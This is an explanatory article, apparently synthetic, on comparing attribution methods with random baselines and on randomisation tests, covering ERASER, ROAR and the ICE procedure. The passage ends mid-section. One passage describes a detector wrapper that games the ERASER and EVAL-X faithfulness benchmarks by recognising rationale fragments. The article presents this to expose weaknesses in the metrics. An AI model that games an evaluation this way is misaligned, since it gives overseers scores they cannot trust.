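# Random baselines and randomisation tests for explanation methods

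## What it means for an explanation to beat chance

An explanation method identifies the parts of an input, or of a neural network, that are responsible for the network's output. It might pick out a few words in a film review that a model has classified, or a few components inside a language model. Users can seldom check such an explanation by inspection, because the computation runs through millions or billions of learned numbers, so researchers score explanations instead. A random baseline is the score that randomly chosen explanations get on the same measure. A randomisation test estimates the probability that a randomly chosen explanation would score at least as well as the method's explanation.

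The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives every input feature (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) an importance score. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) defines an attribution method as a function γ(x, f) that takes an input x and a model f and returns one number for each feature of x, with higher numbers for more important features. For text, researchers often keep only the highest-scoring tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes) and present them as the rationale for the prediction.

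*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a sentiment model scores 0.78 for "positive". One attribution method ranks the words using the model's attention weights, which govern how the model combines information from different words. It ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest, and these two words form the rationale.

Highlighted words can look like a good choice to a reader without reflecting what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call looking good to a reader plausibility and reflecting what the model used faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer, yet the highlights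 would be unrelated to the model's computation. Human approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a map of important words as a claim about the model, which researchers can check by erasing the words and observing how the output changes. They also argue for degrees of faithfulness, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

Erasing a word requires a rule for what goes in its place, called the intervention operator. If a researcher keeps the rationale and deletes everything else, the model reads "gorgeous seductive" and returns 0.72. With infilling, which replaces the other words with words from other reviews, it reads "gorgeous a seductive an" and returns 0.61. Both strings are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the text the model trained on, so part of the drop may come from the odd input and not from the loss of information. *Scaling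 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The attribution must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. For images, *Back to the Baseline* shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the replacement value for removed pixels. The image literature also calls that value a "baseline", a usage unrelated to random explanations.

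### A raw score of 0.8

The same sentiment model gives an empty input 0.50. The full phrase therefore adds 0.28, and the two words alone add 0.22, which is 79 per cent of that increase. This gives the rationale a raw score of 0.8 out of 1, after rounding.

A score of 0.8 can be good or close to chance, depending on how the other pairs of words score. The phrase has five words and so ten possible pairs, nine of which contain at least one of the three admiring adjectives. If a single adjective is enough to produce a positive verdict, almost any pair will score about 0.8, and the attribution method has done little better than choosing at random. If the verdict depends on exactly these two words, the other pairs will score far lower and 0.8 is a success.

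Image attribution has the same difficulty. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that the absolute values of most faithfulness metrics "carry little to no semantic meaning", and so compares each of 14 methods with a pseudo-method that assigns every pixel a random importance. Comparison with a random baseline can also show that a modest-looking number is impressive. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) switched off eight attention heads (components that carry information between word positions) in a language model, which lowered accuracy on a reading task by 8.2 percentage points. Removing any eight heads might do some damage, but removing random sets of eight from the same layers lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, so general damage accounts for about a tenth of the effect.

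Li and colleagues used a matched random baseline, in which the random sets had the same size and layers as the set under test. Random sets need to match the explanation at least in size. Three words usually preserve more of a prediction than two, so a two-word rationale needs to be compared with random two-word sets. Each further property that the random sets share with the explanation rules out another uninteresting reason for a difference between them.

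### The test, step by step

The researcher first fixes a statistic, a single number for which higher means better, before seeing any results. In the example it is the share of the prediction that the kept words preserve. The next choice is what to randomise and what to hold fixed. Here the choice of words varies, while the model, the phrase, the number of words and the operator stay the same. The researcher then draws M random alternatives, scores each exactly as the real explanation was scored, and finds where the observed score ranks among them. The p-value is

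p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high as the observed one) / (M + 1).

The scores of the random alternatives approximate the null distribution, which is the distribution of scores expected if the explanation were no better than a random one. A small p-value means that few random alternatives score at least as well as the explanation.

Take a longer review, with a rationale of 20 words out of 100, so that the possible sets number about 5 × 10²⁰ and repeats are not a concern. With M = 19 random sets and no tied scores, the possible results include these:

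| Random sets beaten | Share beaten | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 19 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 18 of 19 | 95% | 0.10 |
| 17 of 19 | 89% | 0.15 |
| 10 of 19 | 53% | 0.50 |
| 0 of 19 | 0% | 1.00 |

An explanation chosen at random would beat at least 17 of 19 random competitors 15 per cent of the time, so that result is not decisive. With M random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), which only more draws can lower, however good the explanation is. The test can just reach the 0.05 threshold with 19 draws and 0.01 with 99.

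The formula adds one to both B, the number of random scores at least as high as the observed one, and M because the observed explanation is itself one of the M + 1 scores being ranked, and it is at least as high as itself. Many researchers leave the ones out and divide B by M. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. If the null hypothesis is true, B is equally likely to take any value from 0 to M, so B/M equals zero with probability 1/(M + 1), and a p-value of zero would be significant at any threshold. With M = 20 and a threshold of 0.05, the uncorrected test rejects when B is 0 or 1, which happens in 2 of 21 cases, a false-positive rate of 9.5 per cent instead of the intended 5. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn that the error is appreciable in studies with only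 25 to 100 draws. Tests on neural networks that need a lot of compute can easily fall in that range.

Short inputs also limit how small the p-value can be. The film phrase has only ten pairs of words, including the rationale itself. A researcher can score all ten and rank the rationale exactly, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, so a test that enumerates the pairs in that phrase alone cannot reach 0.05.

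### Why chance gives every rank the same probability

The formula assumes that the scores are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. The null hypothesis is that the observed score is another draw from the process that produced the M random scores. Under this hypothesis, if there are no ties, the observed score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks, so each rank has probability 1/(M + 1). With 20 scores in total, the chance of ranking first is 1/20 and the chance of ranking in the top three is 3/20, which are the values 0.05 and 0.15 in the table.

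The win rate is the share of the M random alternatives that the explanation outscores. Under the null, the number it outscores is equally likely to be anything from 0 to M, so the average is M/2 and the expected win rate is 50 per cent.

Ties lower that figure when only strict wins count. Suppose a program draws pairs from the film phrase with replacement. On average, one draw in ten will be the rationale itself, which is a tie. Even if the other pairs all have different scores, a randomly chosen rationale wins only 45 per cent of its comparisons on average. The p-value stays valid because it counts ties against the explanation, but the test becomes conservative, meaning that it rejects a true null less often than its nominal rate.

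The random draws only need to be exchangeable, not independent, so they can be sampled without replacement. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves a similar result for permutation tests, which shuffle labels or orderings. A p-value with one added to its numerator and denominator is valid whenever the whole collection of shuffles is exchangeable. Drawing random words for a fixed model is simpler because the researcher samples directly from a specified null distribution. Hemerik and Goeman call this a Monte Carlo test.

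Statisticians disagree about which tests to call randomisation tests. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, use the term only when an experimenter assigned something at random, and call the rest quasi-randomisation tests. Their example is an Australian hospital trial in which six wards lost their weekend services one after another, in random order. Shuffling that order gave a p-value of 0.083 for a simple difference in patients' length of stay. Six other tests used the same data and statistic but shuffled the calendar months or the wards, either instead of the order or in addition to it, and gave p-values of 0.003 or less. Those tests assumed that the units they shuffled were exchangeable, which was doubtful because wards and months differ in ways that matter to patients.

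In Zhang and Zhao's terminology, most tests of explanations are quasi-randomisation tests, because no explanation method selects its words at random. This does not invalidate them, because the hypothesis being tested is that the selected words are exchangeable with random sets. However, that hypothesis can be false for uninteresting reasons, which limits what a small p-value can establish.

### What a rejection rules out

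A rejection is evidence only against the hypothesis that the explanation scores like another set drawn by the stated rule. The test has a known error rate, and its result applies only to the model, input, operator and statistic used.

"Gorgeous" and "seductive" are the two longest words in the film phrase. A rule that marks the longest words would pick the same rationale without using the model. It would also get the same score and p-value, because the test evaluates the chosen words regardless of how they were chosen. If long words tend to carry the sentiment in film reviews, the rule could beat random sets across a whole dataset. To exclude that possibility, a researcher has to draw random words of similar length or include the rule as a competitor. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* suggests a similar competitor for images, an edge detector, which finds outlines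 without using the classifier.

Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not show that the explanation is unique. A different one, such as "gorgeous" and "witty", might do just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy a binary input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that keeps only A and one that keeps only B both reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, so comparing them with random alternatives cannot distinguish between them.

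"No better than random" also differs from "irrelevant". In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. It may have no statistical association with the outcome, add nothing to predictive accuracy, leave the fitted model's output unchanged, or have no causal effect in the world. A feature can be irrelevant in one sense and important in another, so a result can't be interpreted until the researcher states which sense it concerns. Faithfulness tests concern the fitted model's output, and they require more than a nonzero effect, because deleting almost any word changes the output a little. The explanation has to identify words whose removal or retention matters more than that of other words.

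Failure to reject is weak evidence that an explanation performs at chance. With only ten possible pairs, or with 19 random draws and a strict threshold, even a perfect explanation will fail the test. An explanation that scores worse than nearly all the random ones gets a one-sided p-value close to 1, although its score is as far from chance as that of an explanation that beats nearly all of them. Detecting this difference from chance requires a second test in the opposite direction.

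### Win rate, p-value, effect size and interval

On a single input without ties, the win rate and the p-value carry the same information, because both depend only on the rank. This is no longer true when researchers average over many inputs. Suppose an attribution method has a mean win rate of 56 per cent over 500 independent reviews, with 19 random sets for each. Under the null, the win rate on one review is spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 30 points. The mean over 500 reviews then has a standard error of about 1.4 points and would fall between 47 and 53 per cent in about 95 studies out of 100. A mean of 56 per cent therefore has a very small p-value and is strong evidence that the method differs from chance, even though a random set of words beats the method in 44 per cent of comparisons.

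Researchers measure how far an explanation beats chance with an effect size, which is the observed score minus the mean random score, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores. If random sets average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a score of 0.8 is three standard deviations above chance, but it is only one above if the standard deviation is 0.3. Drawing more random sets makes the effect size estimate more stable without systematically increasing it, whereas it lowers the smallest attainable p-value. Converting the effect size to a p-value with a normal table is risky because the scores of random explanations are often skewed.

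One method can outscore another on most images even when their scores differ very little. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, a related method that needs much less computation, and found that their metric scores were very similar. Yet DeepSHAP won on 60 to 80 per cent of images for most metrics on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, while DeepLIFT won on most of the handwritten digits in MNIST. If two methods both beat random pixels on every image, they each have a win rate of 100 per cent against the random baseline and can only be ranked by comparing them directly.

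A confidence interval shows how precise a study's estimate is. It is usually computed with the bootstrap. A program draws 500 reviews with replacement from the original 500, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the mean win rate. It repeats this several hundred times or more and reports the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. The interval covers only the source of variation that the program resampled. Resampling reviews measures the uncertainty about other reviews of the same kind, while resampling the random word sets measures the noise from having drawn too few of them. Li and colleagues similarly note that running one deterministic prompt repeatedly gives no information about how results would vary across other prompts.

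Results can vary widely between cases even when the average is precise. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masked positions in 30 time series, once in order of attributed importance and once in random order, and measured how fast the forecast changed. On average, the attribution order did clearly and significantly better on both the deletion and the insertion version of the test, but individual series differed substantially from the average. The significant mean is therefore weaker evidence for trusting the explanation of a single forecast than its p-value suggests.

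### Many tests at once

Studies of explanation methods usually test several methods across several models, datasets and operators. When every null hypothesis is true, 100 tests at the 0.05 level will produce about five false positives.

Researchers can control this with a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Basu and Chakraborty apply one, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists missing corrections for multiple comparisons among the statistical failings of interpretability research. The usual correction is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, where q is the tolerated share of false discoveries. The researcher then rejects the null hypotheses for the k smallest p-values.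 Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, and q = 0.05. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the largest k that qualifies is 3, and three results are significant instead of the four that would be without the correction. The limit on false discoveries is guaranteed for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether attribution scores for 116 internal features of a model predicted what happened when the experimenters pushed the model along each feature. After correction, four of eight tests remained significant in the arm with a linear classifier, and two of seven in the arm with a small neural network. In the linear arm, SHAP scores correlated moderately with the importance of features (0.26) but not with the direction of their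 effects (−0.05).

Correction also raises the number of draws a study needs. If 20 tests are corrected together at a q of 0.05 and only one explanation is any good, its p-value must be 0.0025 or less, which takes at least 399 random alternatives. With 19, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. Leaving out the 1s added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value lets it reach zero with few draws, but this creates false positives that correction cannot remove. Phipson and Smyth describe 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero and pass any correction for multiple tests.

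### Random explanations and randomised networks

The tests so far compare an explanation with random explanations of the same trained model. These random explanations may be sets of words, sets of pixels, subnetworks or directions in a network's internal space. A small p-value supports the claim that the parts an explanation picks out matter more to this model than parts chosen at random.

Another family of nulls comes from randomising the model while keeping the explanation method fixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the procedure. Researchers build B networks with the trained network's architecture but random weights, run the explanation method on each, compute the same statistic, and put the results into the same formula, with B in place of M. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The null hypothesis is that the method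 would have found an equally good explanation in a network that had learned nothing. Researchers can also randomise only part of the network, for example by resetting one block of layers, or use a half-trained copy. Each choice isolates a different contribution of training.

Random baselines and randomisation tests can disagree without either being wrong. The output of a network with random weights still depends on some words more than on others. A perfectly faithful attribution method would find those words and beat random sets of words on that network too. If the statistic measures faithfulness, equal scores on trained and random networks are therefore no evidence against the method, though they do count against a claim that the explanation reveals something the model learned.

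A related check compares the explanations themselves instead of their scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes replacing a model's weights with random values and seeing whether the attribution changes substantially. If it hardly changes, it cannot be explaining the model. The paper treats passing this check as necessary but not sufficient, since an attribution can respond to the weights and still be uninformative.

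## ERASER and other benchmarks that report raw scores

The usual raw scores for text rationales come from the benchmark *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). *ERASER* brings together seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews to reading reports of medical trials. It measures plausibility by how well a model's rationales agree with the human markings, and it has two further scores for faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues offered these two scores as a starting point and did not claim that they were the best available.

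### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model m gives to its predicted class j when it reads the text x. Let r be the rationale and x∖r the text without it. Then

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when the input contains only the rationale, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed, so higher is better.

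The sentiment model from the earlier example gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 for "positive" and "gorgeous seductive" 0.72, so the sufficiency is 0.06. Comprehensiveness uses the model's score for the remaining words, "a witty movie". If that score is 0.70, comprehensiveness is only 0.08, a poor result for two words that did well on sufficiency. Both results can be right. The two words are enough for a positive prediction, but removing them barely lowers the score because "witty" remains.

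An attribution method ranks all the tokens, so someone has to decide how many of them form the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either cut the ranking at the average length of the human rationales or average over several lengths. For the average, they remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and compute

average comprehensiveness = 1/(B + 1) × Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖rₖ)ⱼ], summed from k = 0 to B,

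where B is the number of lengths (here five) and rₖ is the rationale at the k-th length. At k = 0 the model still has the whole text, so that term is zero. If the five removals lower the model's confidence by 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.33, the sum is 0.66 and the average is 0.11. Half of it comes from the last removal, when half the text has gone. Sufficiency gets the same treatment.

### What random words score

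DeYoung and colleagues did report a chance level. They gave the tokens random importance scores, repeated this ten times, and printed the mean beside the results for three attribution methods. These were attention weights; gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each token; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the text. The table gives their figures for film reviews (Movies), checking claims against a source text (FEVER), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI).

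| Dataset and score | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Movies, sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
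| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME scores better than random words throughout. Attention scores the same as random words on FEVER, and its sufficiency is worse than theirs on e-SNLI. Attention's comprehensiveness on e-SNLI is 0.105, not far above the 0.081 for random words, because removing almost any words from a short text hurts the prediction.

The chance level also differs greatly between datasets. Random rationales have a sufficiency of 0.122 on FEVER and 0.487 on e-SNLI, where the texts average 16 tokens. A sufficiency of 0.3 would therefore be much worse than chance on FEVER but much better on e-SNLI.

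DeYoung and colleagues reported only the mean of the ten random runs, not their spread, and did not test any differences, so the difference between 0.037 and 0.034 on FEVER could be due to chance. Even if they had reported all ten results, ten would be too few for a test that ranks a method's dataset average among them, because the p-value could not fall below 1/11, or about 0.09. Basu and Chakraborty criticise ERASER for this lack of testing and for using deletion as its only operator. In their comparison, many high ERASER-style scores did not beat random alternatives.

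### Fragments unlike the training data

Deletion leaves out-of-distribution fragments, and the common objection is that their oddness, rather than the lost information, may cause part of the drop in confidence. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) call this version of the objection too weak. They argue that, for one fixed model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop.

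Their own objection is that the model had no fragments to learn from in training, so its output on them depends much more on its random initial weights and its designers' technical settings than its output on ordinary text does. People who read an explanation expect it to describe what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token. Every such test therefore uses the model's output for the mask token alone, which never occurred in training.

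They propose adding fragments to the training data. Each text in a batch gets a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and it also lowered the faithfulness scores. One of their search methods drew many random rationales and kept the best. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of these rationales fell from 55.78 to 31.62 points out of 100.

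Hase and colleagues conclude that the scores are easier to raise when fragments are unfamiliar to the model, because it is then easier to find a subset of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. But they compared two different models, and the second was trained on fragments. Part of the 24-point fall may occur because the second model is better at using whatever words remain, so the fall does not estimate how inflated the original score was.

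The same random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. This shows that LIME often misses rationales that a simple search can find, but not that LIME does no better than chance. The search was allowed about 1,000 runs of the model for each explanation, so LIME was compared with the best of hundreds of random rationales. A rationale that beat all but one of 1,000 random draws would lose such a comparison, yet its p-value would be 2/1,001.

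### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Someone who controls the model can exploit the difference between whole texts and fragments. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues did this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) by building a wrapper that adds a detector network to an existing classifier. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) The detector learns to recognise whether an input is a whole text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale removed, and in the last two cases, which label the rationale supported.

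The wrapper passes whole texts to the original classifier, so predictions and explanations for real inputs stay the same. When the detector recognises a rationale for "positive", the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 in "positive", and when it recognises a text with such a rationale removed, the wrapper returns 0. For example, the original model assigns "positive" a confidence of 0.7 for the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." and 0.4 without the rationale, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.3. The wrapper replaces the 0.4 with 0, which raises the score to 0.7, the maximum for that review.

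Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on ERASER's film reviews, with the top 10 per cent of tokens as the rationale. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 92.4. Comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.59 across four ways of choosing the tokens. It rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for tokens chosen by attention and from 0.01 to 0.65 for tokens chosen at random. Random tokens with the wrapper therefore scored higher than LIME without it (0.38). Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the model was already 85.8 per cent confident when given only the rationales.

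This shows that ranking models by raw comprehensiveness can reward behaviour on fragments that users never see. It doesn't show that published scores are inflated, since a model would have to be built for the purpose. Comparing with random words doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the detector learns to recognise the fragments produced by one attribution method. If random fragments didn't trigger it, that method would score far better than chance for a reason unrelated to how the model handles real text.

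Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a benchmark designed to avoid the problem of unfamiliar fragments. It gives the rationale to a separate evaluator model, trained on randomly masked texts, and measures how often the evaluator gets the label right. For each review, they used only word frequencies in the training set to pick the tokens most typical of the label the classifier had predicted. The evaluator was right 83.7 per cent of the time with ten of these tokens and 92.4 per cent with a hundred, while the classifier reached 92.5 per cent on full reviews. Such tokens would very probably beat random ones as well, although choosing them uses no information about the classifier except its predicted label.

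### Random pixels and retraining

Research on images made comparisons with random choices earlier. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced 9-by-9-pixel squares of each image with random values, starting with those a heatmap ranked highest, and recorded the fall in the classifier's score. They tested three heatmap methods and a random order of squares on 5,040 images from each of two collections. ERASER's averaging over rationale lengths is adapted from their procedure.

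Running a random order through the same damage shows how much the damage alone lowers the score, but the classifier still has to judge pictures unlike any it trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Compute importance scores for every image in the training and test sets.
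2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The better the method is at finding informative pixels, the worse the new network should do.

Retraining had a very large effect. A network trained on intact ImageNet photographs classified 76.68 per cent of them correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels. A network retrained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input. An experiment on artificial data with 12 useless features and 4 useful ones showed the same effect. A ranking that put all the useless features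 first still seemed to work if the model was not retrained, because accuracy fell quickly as features were removed. With retraining, accuracy held until the useful features began to go.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three image collections, with five retrainings in each condition, and compared them with random importance. They found three common methods to be no better than random:

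- plain gradients;
- integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one;
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while it computes the gradient.

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Only two related techniques clearly beat random importance: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

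These results reflect the information in the images more than the faithfulness of the methods, because ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the methods explained. Suppose the beak and the wing each identify a bird and the original network used only the beak. A perfect map would mark the beak, but once the beak was removed, the retrained network would learn to use the wing. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is removed, which is one reason they tested several levels of pixel removal.

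Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in ROAR. They altered finished attribution maps using neither the model nor the data, so the changes could not add information about the model, yet ROAR scores often improved. They traced this to a bias in favour of blurry maps. The bias probably arises because neighbouring pixels can make up for a single missing pixel but not for a whole missing patch. Random importance removes scattered pixels, so a blurry map could score better than random importance without reflecting the network. A better-matched baseline would remove random patches that are as smooth as the map under test.

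### Current reporting practice

Significance tests are still uncommon in this literature. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. An online version of the review from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists 15 papers, about 4 per cent of the total, under significance tests against random or naive explanations. This figure is rough because the 15 include ERASER, which reports scores for a random baseline but no significance test, and the list could miss papers that ran a test without treating it as an evaluation metric.

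Some papers test for significance, but only against rival methods. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) introduced CASE, which maps the image regions that distinguish the predicted class from the classes a network tends to confuse with it. They masked the top 5 per cent of pixels, recorded the drop in the network's confidence, and used paired t-tests to compare CASE with five established methods on four networks. On ConvNeXt, the mean drop for CASE was 0.205, significantly larger than for two rivals, both about 0.17. On two other networks no difference was significant, and on VGG two rivals did significantly better than CASE.

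Williamson and colleagues did not include a random mask. If masking a random 5 per cent of pixels also lowered confidence by 0.2, all these methods could be performing at chance and the t-test results would be the same. Their separate test of class sensitivity has a similar weakness. A method passes if its maps for the two most likely classes have a median overlap significantly below 50 per cent. Two independent random masks, each covering 5 per cent of pixels, would overlap by about 5 per cent, so a method that drew new random pixels for each class would pass easily.

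A method can outperform another method and still be worse than chance. On e-SNLI, where lower sufficiency scores are better, attention scores 0.583 and random words score 0.487, so a method scoring 0.55 would beat attention but do worse than random words.

### Forty wins out of forty

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) report that their method, CAGE, beat row attribution in every comparison. When a language model writes a long answer, each new sentence depends on both the prompt and the sentences already written. Row attribution, their name for earlier approaches, counts only the direct influence of the prompt. CAGE also traces influence through the intermediate sentences. If half the influence on the last sentence comes from the one before it, CAGE passes that half back to whatever influenced the earlier sentence.

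Walker and Ewetz compared the two by deleting prompt sentences in order of importance and measuring how quickly the model's probability for its original output fell. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, one for each combination of five underlying attribution methods, two datasets, two models and two metrics. It also did better in all 40 further comparisons on mathematics questions.

The 40 results are not independent. Both metrics rest on the same kind of deletion test. The five attribution methods explain the same models on the same datasets, and two of them use integrated gradients. Every comparison also involves the same change, from row attribution to CAGE, so anything about a dataset that favours this change will affect many results at once. If the ten results for each pair of model and dataset always had the same outcome, there would be only four independent outcomes, and the probability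 of winning all four by chance would be 1 in 16. If all 40 results were independent, the probability of winning every one by chance would be about one in a trillion. The real probability lies between these two figures, but it can't be determined from the count of wins alone.

The sizes of the differences are more informative. In one comparison, CAGE scored 0.230 and row attribution 0.305, where lower is better. The standard deviations across examples were 0.09 and 0.14, so with hundreds of examples this gap is several standard errors. In another comparison, the scores were 0.184 and 0.185, which also counts as a win. Judging such a small gap requires the per-example differences between the two methods. A bootstrap over examples that keeps each example's results together would account for the dependence between comparisons. CAGE very probably improves on row attribution in several of these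 settings, but the main results include no random ordering, so CAGE's distance from chance is unknown.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do include random selections. They trained a small network to pick out the prompt sentences behind a given sentence of a language model's output. To score a selection, they ran the language model once on the selected sentences and once on all the others. They estimated how strongly each new output implied the original output sentence, then subtracted the estimate for the other sentences from the estimate for the selected ones.

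Random selections scored below zero (−0.244 with one language model and −0.283 with another), apparently because a few random sentences preserve little of the output and removing them leaves most of the prompt intact. The trained network scored 0.108 and 0.228, which is 0.35 and 0.51 above chance, so the raw scores understate its advantage over random selection.

Part of that advantage could come from the number of sentences selected. The random selections were sparse by design, but Rezaee and colleagues did not match their size to the network's selection for each prompt. The standard deviations they report, all below 0.01 for these figures, measure variation across three repeated runs of text generation, not between prompts.

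Rezaee and colleagues also tried a simple program that looks for matching text in the prompt and the output, which scored 0.060 and 0.180, not far behind the trained network. When they switched to a score based on the language model's probability for the original sentence, string matching reached 0.725 with both models, while the trained network reached 0.124 and 0.204. The task was to write a biography from a list of facts, so much of the output repeats the prompt, which makes random sentences an easy baseline to beat.

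## ICE: testing a text rationale against random sets of words

For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues reported one average score for random words beside the scores of real methods. Basu and Chakraborty's ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) instead compares the rationale for each text with random sets of words and gives each comparison a p-value. The test only requires running the model on altered copies of the text, and most of the computation goes into scoring the random sets.

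### The procedure

ICE starts with a model, a text x, a rationale r of k tokens and an intervention operator. In Basu and Chakraborty's main comparisons, the rationale is the top 20 per cent of tokens according to an attribution method. The test then has five steps:

1. Run the model on the full text, on an empty input and on the rationale with everything else deleted or replaced. Record the score for the predicted label each time.
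2. Compute the share of the prediction that the rationale retains.
3. Draw 50 random sets of k tokens from the same text, apply the same operator to each and compute what each retains.
4. Compare the rationale with the 50 random sets to get a win rate, an effect size and a p-value.
5. Repeat for the other texts and the other operator. Average the win rates, compute a bootstrap interval and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the p-values, with a tolerated false discovery rate of 0.10.

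Basu and Chakraborty call the share in step 2 the normalised score retention, or NSR. If f is the model's score for the predicted label and ∅ is the empty input, then

NSR(r) = (f(r) − f(∅)) / (f(x) − f(∅)).

A value of 1 means the rationale alone gives the same score as the full text, and 0 means it does no better than an empty input. Step 4 uses the win rate, effect size and p-value defined earlier, computed from the NSR values with M = 50.

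Dividing by f(x) − f(∅) puts different texts on a common scale. Within one text, the rationale and the random sets of words share the same divisor, so the division keeps their ranking if the divisor is positive. If the empty input scores higher than the full text, the divisor is negative and the division reverses the ranking. If the full text scores only slightly higher than the empty input, the retention can be very large, and a few such texts can dominate an average. For example, when the full text scores 0.52, the empty input 0.50 and the rationale 0.56, the retention is 3.0. Ranking the undivided scores f(r) avoids both problems.

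### The film review, worked through

For "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the model gives the full phrase a score of 0.78, "gorgeous seductive" 0.72 and the empty input 0.50. The full phrase adds 0.28 to the empty input's score and the two words add 0.22, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. This is ERASER's sufficiency on another scale. Sufficiency is the drop from 0.78 to 0.72, and that 0.06 is the 21 per cent of 0.28 that the two words don't retain.

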